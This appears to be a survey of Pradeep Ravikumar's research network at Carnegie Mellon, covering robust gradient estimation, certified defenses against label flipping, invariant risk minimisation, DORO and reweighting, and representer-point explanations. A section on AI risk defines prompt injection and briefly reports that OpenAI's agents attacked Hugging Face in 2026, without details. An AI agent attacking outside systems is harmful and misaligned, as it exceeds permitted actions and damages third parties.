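# Pradeep Ravikumar's students and collaborators and their work on interpretability and robustness

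## The people around Ravikumar and the ideas they share

Pradeep Ravikumar is a professor in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University. He works on the statistical theory of machine learning, the study of what a program can reliably learn from limited and imperfect data. Much of his published work with students and collaborators concerns robustness and interpretability. A robust model keeps working when some of its data are wrong or when conditions change after training, and an interpretable model lets a person find out why it gave a particular answer. The same researchers also study the more basic question of when data are enough to determine the human-meaningful properties that underlie them.

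Ravikumar completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2007 under John Lafferty, then was a postdoc with Martin Wainwright and Bin Yu at the University of California, Berkeley, until 2009, according to a biography on a University of Texas at Austin website. His thesis was on Markov random fields, networks of random variables in which an edge marks a direct dependence, and part of it was about how to infer the edges from data. By 2012 he was an assistant professor at UT Austin, where he won a National Science Foundation CAREER award that year and a Sloan fellowship in 2014, according to the university's news items. He also led the Statistical Machine Learning Group there. He was back at Carnegie Mellon by September 2017, and he now edits the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* with Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois, according to the journal's *Editorial Board* page.

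In his 2021 speaker profile for PMWC, a precision-medicine conference, Ravikumar divided his group's research into "scrappy AI" and "graceful AI." Scrappy AI means learning with few resources by exploiting structure and domain knowledge. Graceful AI means models that withstand corrupted data both in training and in use, keep working when the data in use differ from the training data, and can be explained. The second name presumably refers to graceful degradation, the engineering term for a system getting worse gradually instead of collapsing. Explanation is technically related to robustness, because asking how far a prediction would move if one training example were wrong is close to asking which training examples are responsible for the prediction.

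Ravikumar now calls his team the Statistical & Symbolic Learning Group on his homepage, and a conference biography on Sched lists his recent interest as neuro-symbolic AI, which combines statistical learning with symbolic and causal methods. This later description suits the work on hidden concepts better than "graceful AI" does.

### The network

Writing a paper with Ravikumar does not make someone his student. Runtian Zhai clearly was one, since the title page of the thesis *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) lists Ravikumar and Zico Kolter as co-chairs of the committee. Yeh's own page describes doctoral research "working with professor Pradeep Ravikumar" from September 2017, followed by a post as research scientist at Google Brain. For the other Carnegie Mellon graduates in the table, the titles and years come from the list *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University*, which does not name advisers.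 The evidence linking these graduates to Ravikumar is joint papers listed in ML Anthology's bibliography. That bibliography is incomplete, so "by 2020" in the table means that a joint paper existed in 2020 and perhaps earlier.

| Name | Role | Dates | Thesis | Main line of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adarsh Prasad | Carnegie Mellon doctoral graduate, co-author | Joint papers by 2015; thesis 2021 | *Towards Robust and Resilient Machine Learning* | Estimation from corrupted or heavy-tailed data |
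| Arun Sai Suggala | Carnegie Mellon doctoral graduate, co-author | Joint papers by 2015; thesis 2021 | *Statistical Game Theory* | Robust regression, adversarial robustness |
| Chih-Kuan Yeh | Doctoral researcher with Ravikumar | From 2017; thesis 2022 | *Objective Criteria for Explainable Machine Learning* | Explanation through training examples and concepts |
| Elan Rosenfeld | Carnegie Mellon doctoral graduate, co-author | Joint papers by 2020; thesis 2024 | *Understanding, Formally Characterizing, and Robustly Handling Real-World Distribution Shift* | Distribution shift |
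| Runtian Zhai | Doctoral student; Ravikumar and Kolter co-chaired the thesis | Joint papers by 2020; thesis 2025 | *Contextures: The Mechanism of Representation Learning* | Distribution shift, representations, kernels |
| Che-Ping Tsai | Carnegie Mellon doctoral graduate, co-author | Joint papers by 2022; thesis 2026 | *Towards Theoretical Foundations for Explainable Machine Learning* | Theory of explanations |
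| Goutham Rajendran | Co-author | Joint papers by 2024 | – | Identifiability of concepts |
| Bryon Aragam | Co-author, University of Chicago | Joint papers by 2020 | – | Causal structure, identifiability |
| Victor Veitch | Co-author | Joint paper in 2024 | – | Linear representations in language models |
| Zico Kolter | Co-author, head of Ravikumar's department | Joint papers by 2020 | – | Robustness, AI safety |

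The work in the table's rows overlaps more than the table shows. Tsai wrote with Prasad on estimating quantities from a stream of heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are common. A year later, he wrote with Yeh on the Shapley interaction index, a way of dividing credit for a prediction among groups of input features. Rosenfeld wrote with Kolter and Ravikumar in 2020 on attackers who flip training labels. In 2022, he wrote on models that have to work in new environments, with Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who later sat on Zhai's committee.

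Some of the ties go back to Texas. Cho-Jui Hsieh, listed as an alumnus on the page of UT Austin's *SML Group*, was one of Zhai's co-authors on a 2020 method for training models that withstand adversarial inputs. Ravikumar was publishing on bad data well before he had any of these Carnegie Mellon students. In 2013 he wrote on learning from noisy labels and on robust estimation, both times with Ambuj Tewari, another alumnus listed on that page. Joint authorship shows how an idea could have spread, but not who had it first.

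### The basic concepts

A trained network turns each input into a list of numbers called the input's representation. Formally, an encoder is a function $\Phi$ that maps each input $x$ to a point $\Phi(x)$ in $d$-dimensional space. For example, with $d = 2$, an encoder might map the film review "a delight" to $(2, 1)$ and "a bore" to $(-2, 1)$. The first coordinate alone would then be enough to sort the reviews by mood.

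Zhai uses representations this way through a linear probe, which keeps the encoder fixed and fits only a linear predictor $W\Phi(x) + b$ on top of it. With $W = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, the two reviews score $2$ and $-2$. In the thesis, Zhai tries to explain why this works even though the encoder was trained without mood labels. For example, a language model trained only to fill in missing words can still produce representations that help classify Netflix reviews. Zhai's answer is that an encoder learns the association between an input and some second variable, such as the same text with words masked out.

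Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. From $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ the learner picks the predictor $f$ that minimises the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how bad each error is. In the smallest possible case the model is one constant $c$, the observations are 1, 2 and 3, and the loss is the squared error. ERM then gives the mean, $c = 2$. If a typist enters the last observation as 300, ERM gives $c = 101$, which is nowhere near any of the true values. One bad record was enough, because squaring makes a large error count for far more than its share. Much of robust statistics consists of ways to stop this from happening without throwing away good data.

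Even with perfect records, ERM's guarantees apply only to data like the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. For example, a diagnostic model might be right for 95% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B. If nine in ten patients in the data come from A, the overall accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 90.5\%$. If the model is moved to a region where the two hospitals are equally busy, accuracy falls to 72.5%, though only the mix of patients has changed. In harder cases the relation between input and answer changes too, as when hospital B uses a different scanner and a mark on the image that used to signal disease no longer does.

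A kernel is a function $k(x, x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are. It can serve as the basis of a predictor, which adds up the similarities between a new input and the training examples, each with its own weight:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, k(x_i, x).$$

Suppose the kernel is $k(x, x') = e^{-(x-x')^2}$ and there are two training examples, one at 0 with weight $+1$ and one at 3 with weight $-1$. For a new input at 1, the weighted sum is $e^{-1} - e^{-4} \approx 0.37 - 0.02 = 0.35$, so the prediction is positive, and nearly all of it comes from the example at 0. Predictions in this form are easy to explain because each training example has a term, and the terms add up to the output exactly. Neural networks do not come in this form, which makes their predictions harder to explain, but any representation $\Phi$ defines a kernel through the inner product $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$.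 By that measure, the delighted review above has similarity 5 with itself and $-3$ with the bored one.

Identifiability is the least intuitive of these ideas. A model's hidden quantities are identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as relabelling. The standard example of failure needs only two hidden variables. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be independent standard Gaussians, that is, bell-curve variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

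$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}.$$

The density depends on a point only through its squared distance from the origin. A rotation preserves distances and areas, so it leaves the density as it was. Rotate by 45 degrees, for instance, and the new variables are

$$U = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad V = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

$U$ and $V$ each have variance 1, and their covariance is $\tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$. Since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent, so $(U, V)$ has the same distribution as $(Z_1, Z_2)$.

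Suppose that $Z_1$ stands for the formality of a text and $Z_2$ for its mood, and that an observer sees only $X = g(Z)$. Writing $R$ for the rotation, the observer could also explain $X$ with the hidden variables $RZ$ and the function $g \circ R^{-1}$, which first undoes the rotation. Both accounts fit every possible data set equally well, but in the rotated one each hidden variable is a blend of formality and mood. More data of the same kind or a bigger network will not help, but an extra assumption or a different kind of data will. If the hidden variables were uniform on a square instead of Gaussian, a rotation would be detectable because it would move the square's corners, and only swaps and sign flips would remain undetectable. Data from a second setting, in which formality changes and mood does not, can also distinguish the two accounts. Distribution shift is therefore useful here, although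 it is a nuisance for someone who wants stable predictions.

### Public statements on AI risk

In the descriptions of his research quoted above, Ravikumar discusses reliability and structure but does not mention catastrophic risk. The clearest public statements on that risk from the network come from Zhai and Kolter.

Zhai gives two reasons why people outside learning theory should care about the representations learned by foundation models, which are very large models that others adapt to many tasks. The first, which Zhai discusses at greater length, is that making models bigger yields diminishing returns. The second is safety. Zhai observes that neither side in the debate over whether AI threatens human existence can convince the other, and that world leaders at the Paris summit of February 2025 had heard quite different opinions from their scientists. Zhai argues that a better science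 of foundation models is necessary for understanding the potential risk and agreeing on a protocol for regulation, but does not take a side on how large the risk is. The safety argument motivates the thesis but is not one of its results, since the theorems concern what an encoder learns and how useful that is, not what a model might do with it.

Kolter co-founded the security company Gray Swan AI and holds a post at Bosch. OpenAI announced in August 2024 that he would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024), which he now chairs. In an interview with Kolter, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most…*, O'Brien (2025) describes the committee as a four-person panel with the authority to halt the release of systems it finds unsafe. Kolter was more modest about that authority, saying the committee can "request delays of model releases until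 certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the committee. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice for the role but that the company might still not act on its safety commitments.

As for the risks themselves, Kolter takes a broad view. On a podcast from Carnegie Mellon University he sorted them into four categories:

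- immediate security threats, such as stolen data and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text an AI system will read);
- effects on jobs, the economy and mental health;
- catastrophes that malicious people bring about with AI's help;
- superintelligence that nobody can control, as a long-term scenario.

Prompt injection is closest to Kolter's research with Ravikumar because it amounts to a corrupted input at test time. Kolter (2025) also discussed loss of control with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*. They talked about building AI that solves human problems instead of striving for autonomous general intelligence.

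The committee's work became more pressing in 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that in September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the committee, which Kolter still chaired. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, that Kolter had by then made no public comment on that summer's incidents. Сизов adds that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model, and that OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach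 to safety.

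## Robustness: from corrupted data to changed conditions

### Gradients that outliers cannot drag away

Most models learn by gradient descent. At each step, every training example contributes a gradient, a vector pointing in the direction that increases the loss on that example fastest. The algorithm averages these vectors and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The average is vulnerable because one bad record can shift it by any amount, just as the mistyped 300 shifted the average in the earlier example.

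Classical robust statistics mostly changes the loss, so that large errors count for less, but the versions with the strongest guarantees take too long to compute. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, a paper with Ravikumar and the statistician Sivaraman Balakrishnan, left the loss alone and changed the averaging. The gradient one would really like to have, over the whole clean population, is simply the mean of a distribution of vectors. Any good way to estimate a mean from bad data therefore gives a way to train a model:

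1. Compute the gradient for each example at the current parameters $\theta^t$.
2. Feed these vectors to a robust estimator of the mean, which returns $g(\theta^t)$.
3. Set $\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta\, g(\theta^t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the result falls outside the allowed region, move it to the nearest allowed point.
4. Repeat.

Suppose a model has one parameter and 100 training examples, of which 99 have gradient 0 and one has gradient 10,000. The mean gradient is 100, so a single example causes ordinary gradient descent to take a large step. Splitting the examples into ten blocks of ten gives nine blocks with mean 0 and one with mean 1,000. The median of the block means is 0, so the parameter does not change. For vectors, the paper uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the block means.

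This estimator suits heavy-tailed data, such as financial records, in which the extreme values are genuine. It needs only that the gradients have finite variance. For linear regression with $p$ parameters and noise level $\sigma$, the error after enough steps is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{p \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of fresh examples per step (the proof uses a new batch each time, and $\delta$ shrinks accordingly). With enough data the error goes to zero.

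Contaminated data are harder to handle. In the statistician Peter Huber's model, a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records comes from an arbitrary distribution $Q$, so the data follow $(1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon Q$ instead of the clean $P$. Blocks no longer help much, because if ten of the 100 records are bad and each lands in a different block, the median is as wrong as the mean. Prasad and colleagues instead used an estimator from Lai, Rao and Vempala. It removes the gross outliers and then finds the directions in which the gradients vary most, since bad points that shift the mean a long way also increase the variance. The plain mean is safe in the half of the directions with less variance, and the algorithm repeats the procedure on the other half until only one direction is left.

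Even with unlimited data, an error of order $\sqrt{\epsilon \log p}$ remains in this setting. Some error is unavoidable because no method can distinguish well-disguised contamination from real data. Increasing the number of parameters $p$ from a thousand to a million raises the bound by a factor of only about 1.4.

Hundreds of slightly wrong steps do not add up to a very wrong answer if the population loss is shaped like a bowl, as the proof assumes. Each step then shrinks the distance to the right answer by a factor $\kappa < 1$ and adds an error of at most $\beta$, so the accumulated error stays below $\beta/(1-\kappa)$.

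Prasad and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 38 people, placing ten square blocks on each test image to hide up to 28% of its pixels. Their reconstructions had a mean error of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the best competing method and 0.21 for least squares. The lowest possible error with the given basis images was 0.05. The theory does not extend to deep networks, whose loss is not bowl-shaped, and the user has to supply $\epsilon$, for which the paper offers only a heuristic. Outside the group, *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) included robust gradient estimation in a broader theory as one way to do robust regression, but noted that it does not necessarily achieve the lowest possible error.

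The evidence for deep networks is empirical. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, including Prasad, Kolter and Ravikumar, studied a popular algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They found that its gradients were heavy-tailed, and became more so as the program's behaviour moved further from the behaviour that produced its training data. Practitioners already clipped large values in this algorithm as a rule of thumb. The paper gives an explanation from robust statistics, that the clipping works mainly by offsetting the heavy tails.

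### Certified protection against label flipping

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston, Ravikumar and Kolter (2020) sought a guarantee for each prediction that it would stay the same even if an attacker had flipped up to $r$ of the training labels, for instance by reporting honest emails as spam. A guarantee about a model's overall error offers little protection to someone whose loan application an attacker has singled out.

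Randomised smoothing was a known defence against doctored inputs. ML Anthology lists a 2019 paper on it by Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. That defence adds noise to the input and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. The new paper adds the noise to the training labels instead. Imagine flipping each label with probability $q$, training a classifier, recording its answer for one test input, and doing this over and over. If the winning answer gets a share $p$ of the votes, it stays the winner for any number of malicious flips up to

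$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)}.$$

With $q = 0.3$ and 99% of the votes, the certificate covers four flips. With 60% of the votes it covers none.

The paper uses least squares on fixed features, so each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. A standard inequality then bounds the vote without sampling or training all those classifiers. The weighted sum has the same form as the kernel predictor described earlier, and the paper compares its approach to Yeh's work on how training examples affect predictions.

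On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, flipping 23 training labels was enough to change an undefended model's answer on more than 99% of test images. The defended model classified 81.3% of the test images correctly with a guarantee that 23 flips would not change the answer. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, it kept 50% certified accuracy with up to 175 of the 50,000 labels flipped. The defense reduced accuracy when there was no attack, from 99.1% to 94.5% in telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Its guarantee covers only changes to the labels used to fit the last layer, not tampering with the data used to learn the features.

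### Features that hold in every environment

None of this helps when every record is correct but conditions change. In the earlier hospital example, a scanner mark signalled disease at one hospital but not at the other, whereas signs in the tissue itself would mean the same thing everywhere. Each hospital is an environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a representation $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $\beta$ is optimal in every training environment:

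$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R^e(\Phi,\beta) \quad\text{such that } \beta \text{ minimises } R^e(\Phi,\cdot) \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $E$ is the number of environments and $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The best classifier based on scanner marks would differ between hospitals, so $\Phi$ is meant to drop them.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) checked this reasoning on a simple model of the data in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Some features have the same Gaussian relation to the label in every environment, while others, which fill $d_e$ dimensions, have a relation that varies with the environment. The learner observes a function of both kinds of features and has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. When that function is linear, the best solution to the IRM problem is the truly invariant predictor if and only if $E > d_e$.

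A small example shows where the count comes from. Suppose there are two kinds of scanner mark, each with variance 1. For a sick patient their means are $(1, 3)$ at hospital A and $(3, 1)$ at hospital B, and for a healthy patient the signs are reversed. The sum of the marks has mean 4 for a sick patient at both hospitals, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal at both. Using the sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and it lowers the loss because the sum carries information about the disease. But at a hospital C, where the means for a sick patient are $(-2, -2)$, the sum points to the wrong diagnosis. If C had been in the training data, no combination of the marks would have had the same mean at all three hospitals, and IRM would have dropped them. Each environment adds an equation, and a combination of marks can satisfy them all as long as there are no more equations than kinds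 of mark. Images have very many nuisance features and few training environments, so $E > d_e$ seems unattainable for them.

Counting equations does not work if the function is nonlinear. The proof constructs a predictor that appears invariant on the training data but is not. It draws a ball around each training environment in the space of environmental features, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's data. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, as ERM would. The share of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows, so the penalty that IRM uses in practice is close to zero, and distinguishing this predictor from a truly invariant one would take exponentially many examples. A new environment at a moderate distance lies almost entirely outside the balls, where the predictor is equivalent to ERM.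 If the environmental features' relation to the label has also reversed strongly enough, the predictor gets about 97% of cases wrong.

The nonlinear result proves that a bad solution can satisfy IRM's objective, but it does not show that training will find one. A network that favours simple functions might never learn such a patchwork. Even so, IRM was meant to provide a guarantee that ERM lacks, and it does not provide one in this setting.

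The replies I find most useful to set beside the critique are those that change the algorithm or the assumptions.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) first estimates the subspace that the invariant features span and then fits a predictor inside it. An extended version, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), covers regression with $d_e + 1$ environments. IRM has the same threshold, so the gain is a provable algorithm in place of a difficult optimisation problem. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021), with Rosenfeld and Risteski among its authors, makes further assumptions about how environments vary and needs a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the dimension, while ERM and IRM still need linearly many under the same assumptions. Rosenfeld later studied what several environments can reveal in work on causal representations.

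### Reweighting and the worst-off group

Often the test data contain the same groups as the training data, but in a different mix. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) addresses this by minimising the loss on the worst mix within some range. One version, CVaR, minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. If every group makes up at least $\alpha$ of the data, no group's average loss can exceed this average, so minimising it protects every group without requiring group labels.

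It also gives outliers a lot of influence. In a batch of 100, a mislabelled example has a weight of 1/100 under ERM. Under CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$, it will probably be among the ten examples with the highest loss and have a weight of 1/10. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed the effect in *DORO* on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO did worse than ERM, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. DRO became stable after they removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that ERM fitted worst. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, and DRO deteriorated sharply while ERM hardly changed.

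Their remedy, DORO, sorts each batch by loss, sets aside the top fraction $\epsilon$ as probable outliers, and applies DRO to the rest. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, each step leaves out the example with the highest loss in a batch of 100, though later steps may use it. The table gives the accuracy on the worst-off group, in per cent. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, to be sorted by whether the person has blond hair, and CivilComments has 269,038 online comments, to be sorted by toxicity. The $\chi^2$ method is a version of DRO that uses a different measure of the distance between mixes.

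| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | $\chi^2$-DRO | $\chi^2$ with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO beats the corresponding DRO method in every row, but some of the margins are within the error bars, including both margins on CivilComments. On CelebA, average accuracy also fell from 95% with ERM to about 82% with the $\chi^2$ version of DORO. Training used no group labels, but the researchers chose the best model using a validation set that had them. They tried several ways of choosing without group labels and found none satisfactory.

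A year later, the same four authors published a much more pessimistic result in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022). They considered all methods that minimise a weighted loss over the training examples, with fixed or changing weights. These include most forms of DRO. They proved that in a linear model with more parameters than examples, all such methods reach the same solution as ERM if the training error goes to zero.

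With squared loss, each example can only push the parameters along its own input vector. Suppose training starts from zero with two examples in three dimensions, $x_1 = (1,0,0)$ with target 1 and $x_2 = (0,1,0)$ with target $-1$. The third parameter never moves, so the only reachable point that fits both targets is $(1,-1,0)$. Giving the second example ten times the weight makes the second parameter converge faster, but to the same value. In general, if the input vectors are linearly independent, exactly one reachable point fits all the data, and the weights do not affect which point it is.

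The proof carries over to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. For linear classifiers, the methods all converge to the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest examples as far from the boundary as possible. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to spoil the fit to the training data. An experiment with six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1, illustrates this. ERM, reweighting by group and a group version of DRO all reached the same parameters, both without a penalty and with a weak one. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, they reached different parameters, but the training loss no longer went to zero.

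DORO's gains are compatible with the theorem because the theorem is about where training ends, while the DORO experiments kept a model from every epoch, or pass through the data, and picked the best one. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can help on easy tasks, but cite benchmark comparisons from 2021 in which these methods still brought no significant improvement in realistic applications. They recommend more data or a better starting point through pretraining, or losses that keep a larger margin for small groups. Zhai's later work, including the contexture theory, turned to how pretraining produces representations.

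Recent work supports the theorem but identifies settings where reweighting still works. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) accepts that the weights have no effect after long enough training, but notes that even linear models approach the max-margin solution exponentially slowly, so training in practice may stop well before the weights lose their effect. Reweighting also works when it is confined to the last layer, likely because that layer alone has too few parameters to fit every example. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy averaging 1.0 percentage point above the best comparable method across four datasets. It also reports better results than group DRO, which needs more group labels. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), also about the last layer, cites earlier findings that larger models respond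 less to weights than smaller ones, which is consistent with the theorem.

When reweighting does have an effect, it can do harm. In simulations for *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a common fairness method shifted errors onto small groups in which the predicted outcome was more frequent, and the shift was not visible in overall accuracy.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adopted DORO's filter for a Bayesian method and analysed the convergence of the result. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that the original DORO algorithm has no convergence guarantee, that its error bounds can be worse than those of standard robust statistics, and that it can fail even at estimating a mean. This last failure is possible because, in many dimensions, bad points can together shift a mean without any one of them having an unusual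 loss, and a filter that checks losses one by one will miss them. The estimator that Prasad and colleagues used checks directions for this reason.

### Language models under distribution shift

The largest language model in these experiments was BERT-base, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so the experiments are weak evidence about current systems. The reweighting theorem assumes that training continues until the model fits its data perfectly, but large language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only a few times. The theorem is therefore more relevant to long fine-tuning on a small dataset than to pretraining.

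Scale has not solved the underlying problem. A 2025 survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, concludes that broad training data helps language models cope with mild shifts, but that their performance can drop abruptly when the language changes or the jargon is very specialised. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that existing corrections fall short because they adjust only for differences the model can pick up from the text. If something else has changed too, the adjusted model can remain brittle and its estimated accuracy can be too high. The paper derives a bound that accounts for such hidden variables and uses it to train models.

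Research on natural shifts in users' prompts is at an early stage. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examines how changes in prompts over time and between places and groups affect LLM performance. The researchers trained 81 models on a total of 4.68 million prompts and tested them on 57,600 others. They say such shifts had not previously been studied at scale.

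In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng et al. (2026) extend the search for invariant features to language-model distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. They cite the 2020 critique for the conditions under which IRM fails. They also note that earlier methods were mostly built for classifying images or tables, and that nobody had adapted them to generating text with lightweight fine-tuning.

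## Representers: explaining predictions through training examples and kernels

Robust training limits the harm a bad example can do, but it does not show which training examples influenced a given prediction. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim, Ian Yen and Ravikumar (2018) found that a penalty on a network's last layer is enough to make each prediction a weighted sum over the training examples, like the kernel predictor described earlier.

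### Deriving the representer values

The last layer of most classifiers is linear. Let $h_i$ be the features of training example $i$, meaning its representation just before that layer, and let $w$ be the layer's weights. The example's score is $s_i = w\cdot h_i$. (With several classes, each class has its own $w$ and the argument repeats.) Training minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples plus an L2 penalty, which is a constant $\lambda > 0$ times the squared length of $w$:

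$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(s_i, y_i) + \lambda\|w\|^2.$$

When training has converged, the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero. Writing $\ell'$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, this gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell'(s_i,y_i)\,h_i + 2\lambda w = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i h_i \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_i = -\frac{\ell'(s_i,y_i)}{2\lambda n}.$$

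Multiplying by the features $h_t$ of a test input gives its score:

$$w\cdot h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,(h_i\cdot h_t).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the representer value of training example $i$, and $h_i\cdot h_t$ is the similarity kernel defined by the network's representation. Their product is the example's contribution to the class score. An example is excitatory if its contribution is positive and inhibitory if it is negative. The sum is exact wherever the gradient is zero, so training does not have to find the best possible network, and the earlier layers can have any depth.

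Take two training examples with features 1 and 2 and labels 1 and $-1$. Let the loss be half the squared error and $\lambda = 1/4$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $1 + 6w = 0$, so $w = -1/6$. Since $2\lambda n = 1$, each representer value is simply the label minus the prediction:

$$\alpha_1 = 1 + \tfrac16 = \tfrac76, \qquad \alpha_2 = -1 + \tfrac26 = -\tfrac23.$$

For a test input with feature 3, the first example contributes $\tfrac76\cdot 1\cdot 3 = 3.5$ and the second contributes $-\tfrac23\cdot 2\cdot 3 = -4$. The total is $-0.5$, which equals $3w$. An example that the model fits perfectly would have a representer value of zero, however similar it was to the test input. Examples that the model fits poorly have large values, and mislabelled examples are often among them.

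Many networks are trained without the penalty, so Yeh and Kim's method refits their last layer with one, keeping the outputs as close as possible to the original network's. On VGG-16, an image classifier, the refitting took less than a minute, and the new outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals.

### The first experiments

The natural comparison was with the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had adapted to deep networks in 2017. It estimates how the loss on a test input would change if one training example were given slightly more weight in training. The calculation uses the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and is slow for every new test input. The table gives the time in seconds to score all training examples for one test image.

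| Dataset | Influence function | Representer values | One-off refit for representers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267 | 0.10 | 7.1 |
| Animals with Attributes | 173 | 0.19 | 12.4 |

Influence functions also had numerical problems. For over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the computed influence of every training example was exactly zero.

To test the method as a debugging tool, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse images, which lowered test accuracy to 55%. A simulated inspector then corrected labels in order of the size of $\alpha_i$. The inspector found as many wrong labels as with influence functions, and the retrained model was more accurate.

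In the best-known example, a network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. Each contained an antelope but was labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Training on these images had led the network to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appeared beside something larger.

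The NIPS referees of the submitted version (2018) liked the speed and the debugging results but doubted that the images explained individual predictions. One objected that viewers have to work out for themselves what makes an image inhibitory. Another proposed removing the highest-ranked examples, retraining, and checking whether the prediction changed. Later papers from the group used this kind of test, which statisticians call case deletion, as their main measure.

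### Objections to using the last layer

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, objected that the refitted network is not the one the user wanted to understand and that the explanation depends on the strength of the penalty. For one CIFAR-10 image, the top-ranked training image changed as they varied $\lambda$ between 0.00001 and 0.1. In the two-example case, reducing $\lambda$ from 1/4 to 1/400 moves the prediction only from $-0.5$ to about $-0.6$, but changes the contributions from $+3.5$ and $-4$ to about $+359.9$ and $-360.5$. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that one could call the method intrinsic, meaning part of the model's design, because it needs a regularised last layer.

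The second objection is that test images in the same predicted class got nearly identical explanations. Four different test images had the same top three training images, in the same order. This is unavoidable in the two-example case, since the test feature multiplies both terms and the second example always outweighs the first. Something similar can happen in many dimensions if the last layer gives all members of a class nearly parallel features. This may partly explain the antelope result, where the four images that recur in all 12 errors could reveal a problem with the whole class but little about any one photograph.

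Sui and colleagues' alternative uses a Taylor expansion around the trained weights and needs no penalty. Its explanations differed between images and were close to those of influence functions. In the debugging test, it helped find only about 3% more of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 after 40% of the data was checked.

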